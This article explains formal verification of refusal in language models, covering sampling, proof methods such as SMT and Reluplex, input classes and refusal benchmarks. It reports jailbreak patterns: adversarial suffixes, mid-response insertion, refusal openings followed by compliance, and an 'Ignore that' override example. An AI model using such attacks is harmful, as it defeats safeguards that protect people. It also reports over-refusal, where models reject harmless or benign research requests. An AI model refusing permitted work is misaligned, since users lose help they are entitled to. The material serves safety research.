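# Formal verification of refusal in language models and agents: what proofs can and cannot guarantee

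## What refusal is and what a proof about a network says

Formal verification of refusal is the attempt to prove mathematically, rather than check on examples, that a language model declines every request in a specified class. As part of AI safety work, developers train models to refuse requests for help with, for example, making a weapon or committing fraud. The proof techniques come from formal methods, a branch of computer science, and engineers already apply them to processor designs and aircraft software. Nobody appears to have proved that a large deployed model refuses a broad class of requests in ordinary language, and the existing results prove narrower statements.

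### How a language model produces a response

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than a hundred thousand entries. The model first replaces each token of the prompt with an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers, and then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention step, which mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

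Suppose only three tokens could come next after a harmful request: "Sorry" with a score of 2, "Sure" with 1 and "Well" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software around the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or the response reaches a length limit. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Sorry" rises to about 87%, and at zero the software always takes the token with the highest score.

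A language model gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, represent the possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the tree of 20-token responses has 10¹⁰⁰ leaves. Almost all have a negligible probability, but with an ordinary prompt and ordinary sampling, few have a probability of exactly zero.

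### What counts as refusing

A refusal is a response that withholds what the user asked for. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify responses as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance. They judge responses by what they deliver, because a model may say it refuses and then answer anyway. They gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 recent models, which complied in 21% of cases (17% fully and 4% partially). In another 2%, a safety filter outside the model blocked the request.

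The opening words of a response don't reliably show whether the rest is harmless. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) with harmful examples. For 32 requests, the model gave a probability of at least 0.9 to opening with a refusal, and in 22 of these cases harmful text followed. A proof that the first token is "Sorry" would therefore not guarantee that the full response is free of harmful text.

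Models acquire this behaviour in training. A developer first trains a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Even a base model can refuse a harmful request. *MLLMEraser* (2025) shows the base model Qwen2-VL-7B declining to write a false product review without any dedicated safety training, so the claim in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that base models do not refuse harmful requests is a little too strong. Later training makes refusal far more regular, and a small amount can be enough. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 examples of refusing. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then complied with only 2% of the requests in a standard harmful set, but it also refused a harmless request to explain how to blow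 up a balloon.

Further training can undo the refusal behavior a model learned earlier. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data such as general instructions and medical questions. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 resulting models. A proof about a model applies to one fixed set of parameters, so it no longer applies once those parameters change.

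### From text to actions

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop in which the system perceives its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts and observes the result until it reaches its goal or runs out of budget. The model writes text in an agreed format, and the program reads it as a command to a tool, such as one that searches the web, runs code or sends e-mail. The program then adds the tool's output to the model's context for the next step. A memory carries information from one step or session to another. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, lists only systems that can write to a computer and choose their own tools, among other requirements.

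Refusal has to cover more in an agent than in a chatbot, because the model reads web pages and files that its user never wrote, and a harmful task may consist of steps that each look innocent. But an agent also has an ordinary program between the model's text and the outside world, which a chatbot lacks, and that program can block a command whatever the model has written.

### Tests and proofs

Evaluators usually test whether a model refuses by running collections of harmful prompts, while red-teamers, human or automated, search for prompts that get past the training. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that red-teaming shows "the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible". When responses are sampled randomly, one test cannot establish that the model will consistently refuse even the prompt tested. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025)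 ran 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, received different verdicts on different runs.

A proof covers a whole set of inputs at once. Its general form is:

for all x in X, the output f(x) satisfies P.

Here f is the network, X is the set of inputs (the input class) and P is the condition on the output. X and P together make up the specification, which is often the hard part to write. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) points out that if we could define mathematically which pictures show a dog, we would probably not need a network to recognise dogs. It is similarly hard to define "harmful request" mathematically.

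Bollig's lecture notes also contain a network small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs and three hidden units, and it computes

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Let X be all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, and let P be "the output is at most 1.5". A test on the pair (0.3, 0.8) gives 0.8, which is fine. A million further tests would cover a million further pairs, out of infinitely many. The proof takes two lines. If x₁ is the larger input, the terms add up to x₁; if not, they add up to x₂. Either way the output is at most 1, so no pair in X can break the condition.

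Programs that do this automatically, called verifiers, usually turn the question round. They search for a violation:

is there an x in X for which f(x) does not satisfy P?

Searching for an input that violates P is equivalent to checking that P holds everywhere, and it suits solvers, which are built to find values that meet a list of constraints. In the example, the constraints are that both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and that the output exceeds 1.5. If some values meet all the constraints, the query is satisfiable (SAT), and those values are a counterexample. If none do, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), and the property holds. SAT therefore means that the property fails, though newcomers often read it the other way. If the property had instead required an output of at most 0.9, the solver would have returned SAT with a counterexample such as (1, 0), for which the output is 1.

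### Sound and complete

Exact reasoning quickly becomes too computationally demanding as networks grow, so many verifiers compute ranges instead. In the small network, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first term lies between 0 and 1. The second term also lies between 0 and 1, and the third is always 0. Adding the ranges puts the output between 0 and 2. This range is correct but loose, because the first two terms cannot both be 1 for the same pair of inputs. It is enough to prove "at most 2.5", but for "at most 1.5", which is also true, the verifier has to return "unknown".

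A verifier of this kind is sound, meaning that it never reports "proved" for a false property, but it is not complete. A complete verifier, given enough time, always ends with either "proved" or "violated", typically by splitting the input class into smaller pieces until every piece yields an answer. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, the problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, so a complete method can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), verifying networks with more than a few million neurons remains a challenge in practice.

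Of the two properties, researchers in this field care more about soundness. In the annual competition for verifiers, a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 150 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. An UNSAT answer can't be checked this way, so accepting it means trusting the verifier, unless the verifier also writes out a proof that a separate program can check.

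### Three kinds of guarantee

A certificate is a guarantee for a stated class of inputs. Published certificates for language models differ in what they cover and in whether the guarantee is certain, and "verified" can describe any of them.

A guarantee can be certain for every input in a class, as in the ReLU example. Most people would expect a proof of refusal to give this kind of guarantee. Kezins and colleagues pursued it for guard classifiers, separate models that score text as harmful and block what scores above a threshold. Their inputs were internal vectors rather than prompts. They took the vectors that 10,000 toxic texts produced just before the classifier's final step, drew boxes around them, and checked whether every point in a box would score as toxic. For all three classifiers they built, one of them based on Llama-3.1-8B, the result was SAT, meaning that the boxes contained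 points the classifier would let through. The method cannot determine whether any actual text leads to such a point.

For a single prompt, it is possible to compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response is acceptable. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that does this for a fixed prompt and an oracle, which is a deterministic test that labels a complete response as acceptable or not. One oracle checks whether the response contains any of 3,294 e-mail addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company e-mail. The program explores the tree of possible responses, starting with the most probable branches, and adds up the probabilities of acceptable and unacceptable responses. If acceptable responses account for 93% of the probability so far, unacceptable ones for 2%, and unexplored branches for the remaining 5%, the true probability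 of an acceptable response lies between 93% and 98%. These bounds have no confidence level attached because the program adds up probabilities instead of estimating them from samples. The experiments used models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and responses of at most 32 tokens. Nazeri and colleagues compute only a lower bound on the probability of harm, which can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt but not that it is safe. Both kinds of result apply only to the exact wording of the prompt, so a reworded request needs a new computation.

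The remaining possibility is a statistical claim about a distribution of prompts. An evaluator draws prompts at random from a defined source, checks each one, and infers a range for the failure rate across the whole source, with a stated confidence. If 300 random prompts produced no failures, the standard Clopper–Pearson interval would put the failure rate below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. Wadhwa and colleagues combined this method with their bounds for single prompts. They drew 300 prompts that wrapped requests for private addresses in adversarial instructions, and called a prompt risky if the model had a more than 10% chance of leaking an address. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in that distribution were risky for each of the five models. These figures apply only to prompts drawn the way the evaluator drew them. An attacker searches for prompts that fail instead of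 drawing them at random, so even a 1% failure rate gives little assurance against attack.

Model size affects some of these guarantees more than others. Proving something about every input in a class requires tracking each nonlinear operation in the network. Kezins and colleagues note that the standard methods do not scale to the depth of modern transformers, so they analyzed only the final step. The probability bounds need only the model's next-token probabilities, so a larger model mainly makes each forward pass take more computation, while a longer response makes the tree larger. Which guarantees can be obtained for refusal therefore depends on the model's size and the inputs to be covered.

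## Writing "the model refuses" as a formal property

The sentence "the model refuses harmful requests" can't be verified as written because it doesn't define exactly which inputs are harmful or which outputs count as refusals. Researchers therefore replace "harmful requests" with a set of inputs that a program can handle, and "refuses" with a condition on the output that a program can check. Both replacements change the meaning, so a correct proof can still show less than a reader thinks it does.

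### Sets of prompts

| Input class | Can a program decide membership? | Size | Match with what people mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finite list of prompts | Yes, by looking the prompt up | The length of the list | Exact for the listed wordings, but misses every rewording |
| A prompt with up to k words replaced from a fixed table | Yes | About 1.2 million for 20 words, 10 substitutes per word and k = 3 | Fairly close, though some replacements change the meaning |
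| A prompt followed by any text of up to d tokens | Yes | About 10⁹⁴ for d = 20 | Covers many attacks, but also additions that make the request harmless |
| A template or a regular language | Yes, in one pass through the text | From a handful to infinite | As good as its author's foresight |
| A box in embedding space | Yes, by comparing coordinates | Infinitely many points, few of which match a text | Poor |
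| All requests for harmful help | No agreed test exists | Unlimited | Exact by definition |

If the property covers a finite list of prompts and the software always picks the highest-scoring token, running the model once on each prompt proves whether the property holds for that list.

Replacing words extends the list automatically. In a 20-word prompt with 10 substitutes for each word, there are 200 ways to change one word, 19,000 ways to change two and 1,140,000 ways to change three. If any number of words may change, the class contains 11²⁰ prompts, or about 7 × 10²⁰. Some changes alter what the prompt asks. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, varied the words in medical queries but left out negation, because "pain when straightening knee" would have become "no pain when straightening knee".

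A template has fixed words and slots, as in "How do I get into a locked [place] without [object]?". A regular language is more general. It is any set of texts that a machine with finitely many states can recognise while reading from left to right, and it can be infinite, for example by allowing "please" any number of times. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, built a programming language for describing such classes. One example, taken from earlier work, covers whole conversations. Each harmful question is a node in a graph, and links join questions with related meanings. A conversation follows a path through the graph without repeating a question, and the model must not give a harmful response at any turn. A graph of seven questions, all linked to one another, would contain 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 three-turn conversations. An evaluator could run them all, but Chaudhary and colleagues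 use far larger classes and sample from them at random. They dismiss word lists and similar classes as "toy specifications".

Nobody has a test for whether a prompt belongs to the last class in the table. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that such properties come from human ethics, which are "not inherently formal". A developer could train a classifier to decide which requests are harmful, but the class would then be whatever the classifier flags, and its mistakes would become part of the definition. Every prompt must also be either in a formal set or out of it, even when the case is doubtful. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorted 300 requests on sensitive topics into five levels of harm and labelled 100 of them "borderline".

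### Too many prompts to check

Attackers often leave a harmful request as it is and add text that makes the model more likely to comply. The natural input class for this attack is the request followed by any text up to a certain length. With 20 free tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible additions is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³,

or about 10⁹⁴. Shorter additions raise the total by only 0.002%. A computer that had checked a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them.

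*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states that any sound "black-box" verifier, which can only send prompts and read responses, needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the class in the worst case, however it chooses its prompts. The paper gives no proof, but the argument is short. If a verifier reports "proved" after skipping one prompt, it would also report "proved" for a second model that complies with that prompt and responds identically to all the others, because it receives the same responses from both. The second report would be false. A verifier may find a violation early if there is one, but it can confirm that there is none only by trying every prompt in the class.

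The argument makes no assumption about the model's inner workings, so a verifier could get around it by reading the parameters and reasoning about many prompts at once. According to Agarwal and colleagues, universal verification is tractable only if the class has a compact symbolic description, such as a regular language or a logical constraint. A compact description isn't enough, because "any text of up to 20 tokens" is a regular language and the lower bound applies to it in full. The verifier also needs a simplified but faithful description of the model. Agarwal and colleagues propose converting a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine with a number attached to each transition. The computation needed for this conversion still grows exponentially with the length of the text, and they have not tried it on a real language model.

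Another problem with allowing any added text is that it can change what the prompt asks for. Suppose the original request is for help breaking into a neighbour's house, and the added text is "Ignore that. What is the capital of Peru?" The combined prompt belongs to the class, and a sensible model would answer "Lima", but this answer violates a specification that requires a refusal for every prompt in the class. For this class, it makes more sense to require that the response contain no harmful content than to require a refusal.

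### Boxes that contain few sentences

Most verifiers for neural networks come from work on images, where the usual input class is a small box around one example, within which each pixel may vary slightly. Nearly every point in the box is a picture that someone could show to the network. For language, researchers draw the box around an embedding. A program can easily check whether a point lies in the box, and solvers handle the shape well.

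Text is discrete but the embedding space is continuous, so most points in the space do not correspond to any sentence. A counterexample inside the box may therefore not match anything a user could type, and there is no general way to convert a point back into text to check. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap.

Casadio and colleagues tested a small classifier that had to recognise questions such as "Are you a robot?". A separate model turned each sentence into a vector, and the classifier received 30 numbers. The researchers drew a box around each of 3,400 such questions, within which every number could move by 0.005 in either direction. A verifier proved that the classifier gave the right answer everywhere inside 88.67% of the boxes. The figure was 97.86% for 989 medical queries. But the researchers also generated reworded versions of the sentences, with typing errors,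 repeated words or changed word order. Only 1.95% of the 144,500 reworded robot questions and 10 of the 11,209 reworded medical queries fell inside any box.

A box small enough to verify covers hardly any paraphrases, at least with this method of drawing it, because volume in many dimensions shrinks very quickly as the sides get shorter. A box with sides of 0.01 in 30 dimensions has a volume of 0.01³⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰. Making every side ten times longer multiplies the volume by 10³⁰. The larger boxes held 38% of the reworded robot questions and 28% of the medical ones, but the same verifier succeeded on none of the robot boxes and only 5% of the medical ones.

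Casadio and colleagues did better by fitting each box to variations of a sentence. For the robot questions, boxes built from word-level changes contained 48% of the rewordings. A complete verifier verified 12% of these boxes, compared with 2% of ordinary boxes of similar volume. For medical queries, boxes built from machine-written rephrasings contained 29% of the rewordings, and the complete verifier verified 62% of the boxes. These are real improvements, but they concern a tiny classifier and two narrow topics, and the rewordings came from automatic rules and a rephrasing program rather than an attacker.

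A box can also contain sentences that don't belong. Casadio and colleagues asked a chatbot to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and received "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the speaker is human. If the new sentence's embedding falls inside the box, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong. Regions built from a model's hidden states can also leave out texts they should contain. The box that Kezins and colleagues fitted to toxic texts in Llama-3.1-8B captured only 23% of the toxic texts held back for testing.

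### Conditions on the response

The easiest condition to verify concerns the first token. The refusal margin is the score of a chosen refusing token minus the highest score of any other token. In the earlier example, where "Sorry" scores one point more than "Sure", the margin is 1. A positive margin guarantees that "Sorry" comes first when the software always takes the top token. With random sampling at a temperature of 1, this margin still leaves a 33% chance of a different opening. If V is the size of the vocabulary and m the margin, every competing token scores at least m below the refusing one, so the probability of the refusing token is at least

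1 / (1 + (V − 1)e⁻ᵐ).

For a vocabulary of 50,000, a margin of about 15.4 is needed to guarantee a probability of 99% from the margin alone.

Someone also has to choose the refusing tokens. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) extracts them from the behaviour of two diffusion language models, which fill in a response over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. The top ten tokens for one model include "sorry" and "cannot". They also include "but", "assist", "information" and "provide", any of which could begin a helpful response.

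Checking for a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize" removes some of this ambiguity and works quite well on ordinary responses. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models handle requests from biology research, searched the first 600 characters of a response for refusal phrases. On a sample of 150 responses, the search agreed with a panel of three judge models in 97.3% of cases. But a verifier or an attacker looks for the exceptions, which are easy to construct. A response that begins "I'm sorry, I can't help you break in" and continues "but locks of this type usually open if you" contains a refusal phrase and gives the help anyway. The fine-tuned model described earlier often did this.

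Refusal training may make such failures more likely. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares chat models with their base models and finds that training changed the first few tokens of responses to harmful requests far more than the later ones. The opening influences what follows, and even a base model appeared safe when the researchers started its response with a refusal. But once a response departs from the usual opening, the model may comply. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), attackers can also exploit this by inserting text in the middle of a response.

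A real refusal can also lack a refusal phrase. Li and colleagues have a category for implicit non-compliance, in which the reader has to infer that the model has declined. For instance, a model may reinterpret a harmful request as a harmless one and answer that instead, without saying so. A specification that requires a refusal phrase would count this response as a violation.

An oracle that judges the complete response avoids the problem of early and late tokens, but the proof then depends on the oracle's accuracy. A program that searches for exact e-mail addresses will pass a response that spells an address out in words. A judge model can detect such tricks, but it also makes mistakes. In 95 of 100 cases, the judge that Li and colleagues used agreed with human coders on whether a response complied. A few wrong labels shift the result of an evaluation only slightly, but in a proof they become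 part of the property, so a response that the judge wrongly approves counts as safe.

People mostly care that the response contains no harmful content, but passing even a perfect test for this wouldn't show that the model had refused. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave harmful requests to models that could look up web pages. They then examined harmless responses from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In 51.5% of cases, the model cited language difficulties or produced an answer that was too confused or generic to use. All of these would count as refusals under the instructions Kim and Kim gave their human raters, because none provided the requested information. Whether the difference matters depends on the purpose. A useless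 answer does no harm today, but that protection may disappear when a developer improves the model's Hindi.

A specification for an agent has to cover its actions as well as its text, and permission policies do this. Otherwise, a model could satisfy the specification by writing a refusal while still issuing a harmful command.

Xue (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, instead treats refusal as a case of following rules. Suppose the model is given the facts A and D and the rules "A implies B", "A implies C", "D implies E" and "C and E together imply F". It should first derive B, C and E, and then F. Xue requires the model to keep the facts it has, apply every rule that fits, and derive nothing else. An attack that suppresses the rule "D implies E" removes both E and F from the result. If D stands for "the user asks how to build a bomb" and F for "deny the request", the attack has bypassed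 the refusal. All of this is exact within the logic, but translating prompts into the logic is still difficult, because someone has to decide which prompts make D true.

### A model that refuses everything

A specification that only requires refusals has a trivial solution. A program that ignores its input and always prints "Sorry, I can't help with that" satisfies every condition discussed so far, for every input class, and the proof takes one line. A developer who trains a model to pass verification may therefore push it toward refusing everything.

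*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B that was forced to begin every response with "I can't". The agent refused all the harmful tasks in one web-browsing benchmark, but it also rejected harmless tasks in two other benchmarks so often that it became much less useful. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier study of 32 models, which found that those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

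A usable specification therefore needs a harmful class H, a benign class B and a condition for each:

for all x in H, the response to x contains no harmful content;

for all x in B, the response to x gives the help requested.

The condition on B is hard to check. "Does not refuse" is too weak, since a model that only ever replies "Sure!" would meet it. Checking that a response helps means judging whether it is correct, for every kind of request in B. H and B must also be kept apart. If H contains a harmful request followed by any 20 tokens, it includes the question about Peru, which should also be in B. A model can still satisfy both conditions if the one on H is "no harmful content", but not if it requires a refusal.

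In tests, researchers usually settle for measuring refusal rates. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which modifies a model's parameters to make it refuse selected categories of request, treats the modified model as deployable only if it refuses at most 10% of benign requests. Another measure, Youden's J, is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A perfect model scores 1, while a model that always refuses or never refuses scores 0.

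### Disagreement over what to refuse

All of this assumes someone can say which requests belong in H and which in B. Weidener and colleagues found that current models differ widely on this question. They wrote 141 prompts about protein design in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group describe the same task and differ mainly in the protein involved. One group asks for a molecule that binds tightly to a human growth-factor receptor in the first prompt, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the second and a bacterial toxin in the third. They used official databases and lists of dangerous organisms to label each prompt benign, borderline or "dual-use", meaning that the work could serve both research and harm.

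In May 2026, the researchers ran each prompt five times on 19 models. The share of strict refusals, in which the model declined or steered away from the task, ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The table gives figures for five of the models. The first J column compares benign prompts with dual-use ones, and the second compares them with a separate set of 15 openly harmful prompts.

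| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | J, dual-use | J, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Part of this spread reflects weak refusal training rather than different standards for what is acceptable. Llama 3.3 70B and two other models refused the openly harmful prompts in only 1 of 75 attempts. But the eight models that refused these prompts at least 95% of the time still differed widely on the main set, with refusal rates from 7.8% to 94.6%.

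How well Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview satisfies the property depends on the choice of H. If H contains only openly harmful requests, the model is close to ideal, with a J of 0.92. If H also includes dual-use research requests, the model fails on most of those. A developer could defend either choice, because the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research.

The definition of refusal also changes the results. Across all models, Weidener and colleagues counted 30.2% of responses as strict refusals. Adding empty, cut-off and off-topic responses brings the figure to 31.5%, and adding responses that help only in part brings it to 47.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave partial help in 64% of its responses to dual-use prompts. A yes-or-no specification has to classify these responses as either refusal or compliance. The paper's definition of strict refusal is also inconsistent, since its methods section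 includes non-responses and leaves out indirect refusals, while its results section does the reverse.

The property must also specify whether the model itself or other software is refusing. When Anthropic's models refused the 15 openly harmful prompts, a content filter in the service had blocked the request every time. A proof about the model's parameters would not cover these refusals, because they came from other software.

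Even the openly harmful set required human judgement, because programs could check only two of the five criteria a prompt had to meet: that the target was on an official list of dangerous agents, and that the prompt mentioned no defensive or medical purpose. People had to decide whether the prompt explicitly aimed to make something more harmful, whether it asked for practical instructions, and whether it was specific enough for independent reviewers to agree that a model should refuse. The resulting set has 15 prompts, and a program can check whether a prompt belongs to it by looking it up in the list.

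## How an SMT solver proves a property of a small network

A program can find an exact proof when a network has few inputs and the property fits into one inequality. The standard tool is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a set of logical formulas with arithmetic has a solution. To search for a violation, the user writes the whole network, the limits on its input and the negated property as constraints on numbers.

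### A proof with two neurons

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x),

h₂ = ReLU(−x),

m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂.

Let x stand for the prompt and m for the refusal margin. The property is that m is positive for every x in the range.

Each layer of such a network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants and applies ReLU. The multiplications and additions translate directly into linear equations. ReLU doesn't, but it has only two cases, so each hidden unit becomes a choice:

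either x ≥ 0 and h₁ = x, or x ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0;

either x ≤ 0 and h₂ = −x, or x ≥ 0 and h₂ = 0.

The input limits add −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the negated property adds m ≤ 0. Without the word "or", this would be an ordinary system of linear inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for such systems, usually finds a solution or shows that there is none very quickly. The solver therefore gets rid of each "or" by trying the cases separately:

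- If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so m = 1.5 − x. For m to be 0 or less, x would have to be at least 1.5, but x is at most 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so m = 1.5 + x. For m to be 0 or less, x would have to be at most −1.5, but x is at least −1.

Neither case has a solution, so the answer is UNSAT and the property holds. The margin is at least 0.5 for all of the infinitely many inputs.

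If we change 1.5 to 0.9, the margin in the case x ≥ 0 becomes 0.9 − x, which is negative for x = 1. The solver returns SAT with this value as a counterexample, and running the network once confirms it, giving h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and m = −0.1. Tests at −0.7, 0 and 0.5 would all have given positive margins, because the property fails only in the outer tenth of the range.

For a real model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the negated property would be that at least one of 49,999 inequalities holds, with one inequality for each competing token.

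The number of cases is the main difficulty. Two ReLUs have four combinations of states, although in this example the sign of x determines both. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A useful solver can check only a tiny fraction of them individually.

### Splitting as late as possible

The best-known solution is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which combines ReLU constraints with the simplex method. It stores each ReLU's input and output as separate values and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU constraint. It then repairs violated constraints one at a time and splits into cases only when the repairs stop working.

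In the example with 0.9, a violation requires h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0.9. All values start at 0, which breaks this constraint, so the program can raise h₁ to 0.9. The value going into h₁'s ReLU is still 0, so the program raises it to 0.9 to match, which forces x to be 0.9. The value going into the other ReLU becomes −0.9, so h₂ should be 0, which it already is. Every constraint now holds, so the program has found a counterexample, x = 0.9 with a margin of exactly 0, without splitting. Katz and colleagues work through a nearly identical query.

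With 1.5 in place of 0.9, no sequence of repairs can succeed. Raising h₁ to 1.5 would require an x above its limit, and sharing the amount between h₁ and h₂ violates one of the ReLU constraints. After repairing the same ReLU five times, a threshold that worked well in experiments, the program splits on that ReLU and rules out both cases as before.

Reluplex reduces the number of cases in two further ways. First, it computes tighter limits on each value as the search proceeds. If the limits show that a ReLU's input must be positive, or must be negative, the program doesn't need to split on that ReLU. Katz and colleagues often found that once the program had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, these limits settled all the rest. Second, the program identifies which choices led to a contradiction. If it has made eight nested choices and the contradiction follows from the first five, it can undo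 the last three at once.

To compare Reluplex with general-purpose solvers, Katz and colleagues gave each program eight simple queries about networks with 300 ReLUs and a limit of four hours per query. For the other SMT solvers, they wrote each ReLU as an if-then-else formula:

(assert (= y (ite (>= x 0) x 0)))

Of these solvers, CVC4 and Z3 solved none of the queries, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. However, all eight queries had solutions, so this comparison doesn't show how the programs perform on proofs. Reluplex also gained speed by using ordinary floating-point numbers where SMT solvers normally calculate exactly, so rounding errors could in principle make a result wrong.

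### Marabou and branch-and-bound

Reluplex developed into a larger tool called Marabou. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that no longer uses the Reluplex repairs by default. This version adds up how far the current values are from satisfying all the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce the total to zero. If it succeeds, it has found a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits on the ReLU that seems to affect the total most. On 745 test queries, it was at least twice as fast as an early version in 428 and at least ten times as fast in 263.

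Marabou can also write out a proof when the answer is UNSAT. In the two-neuron example, the case x ≥ 0 requires both x ≥ 1.5 and x ≤ 1, which together give the contradiction 1.5 ≤ 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that any linear system without a solution yields a contradiction of this kind when its constraints are multiplied by suitable numbers and added. Marabou's certificate is a tree that records every split and, at the end of each branch, the numbers that produce the contradiction. A separate checker only has to do the arithmetic, which is much simpler than searching.

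Many of today's leading verifiers use branch-and-bound, which computes a range for the output and splits the problem only if that range doesn't show whether the property holds. For the network with 1.5, simple interval arithmetic puts m between −0.5 and 1.5, which is too wide to prove the property. Once the program splits on the sign of x, the range is 0.5 to 1.5 in both halves, which completes the proof. The cases are the same as before, but computing a range takes less computation than solving a linear system. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that one such method, β-CROWN, builds the splits into the range computation, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases in parallel.

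Speed on graphics processors now matters a great deal. In the 2023 verification competition, α,β-CROWN, which includes this method, solved 721 problems, while Marabou solved 594, the most of any tool that ran on ordinary processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that α,β-CROWN also won that year's competition, and Marabou is not among the 13 tools it lists. Tools of each kind now also use techniques from the other. Marabou computes ranges at every step of its search. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, records combinations of ReLU states that led to a contradiction and skips them later, a technique from logic solvers. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the original algorithm to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

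### The collision-avoidance networks

The standard example of successful exact verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system under development for unmanned aircraft. It originally used a table of more than two gigabytes that listed the best advice for each situation. Because certified aircraft computers have little memory, engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

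Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that cover entire ranges of situations and checked them with Reluplex. The table shows six of them, with the total time and number of splits over all networks for which Reluplex produced an answer.

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result | Time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
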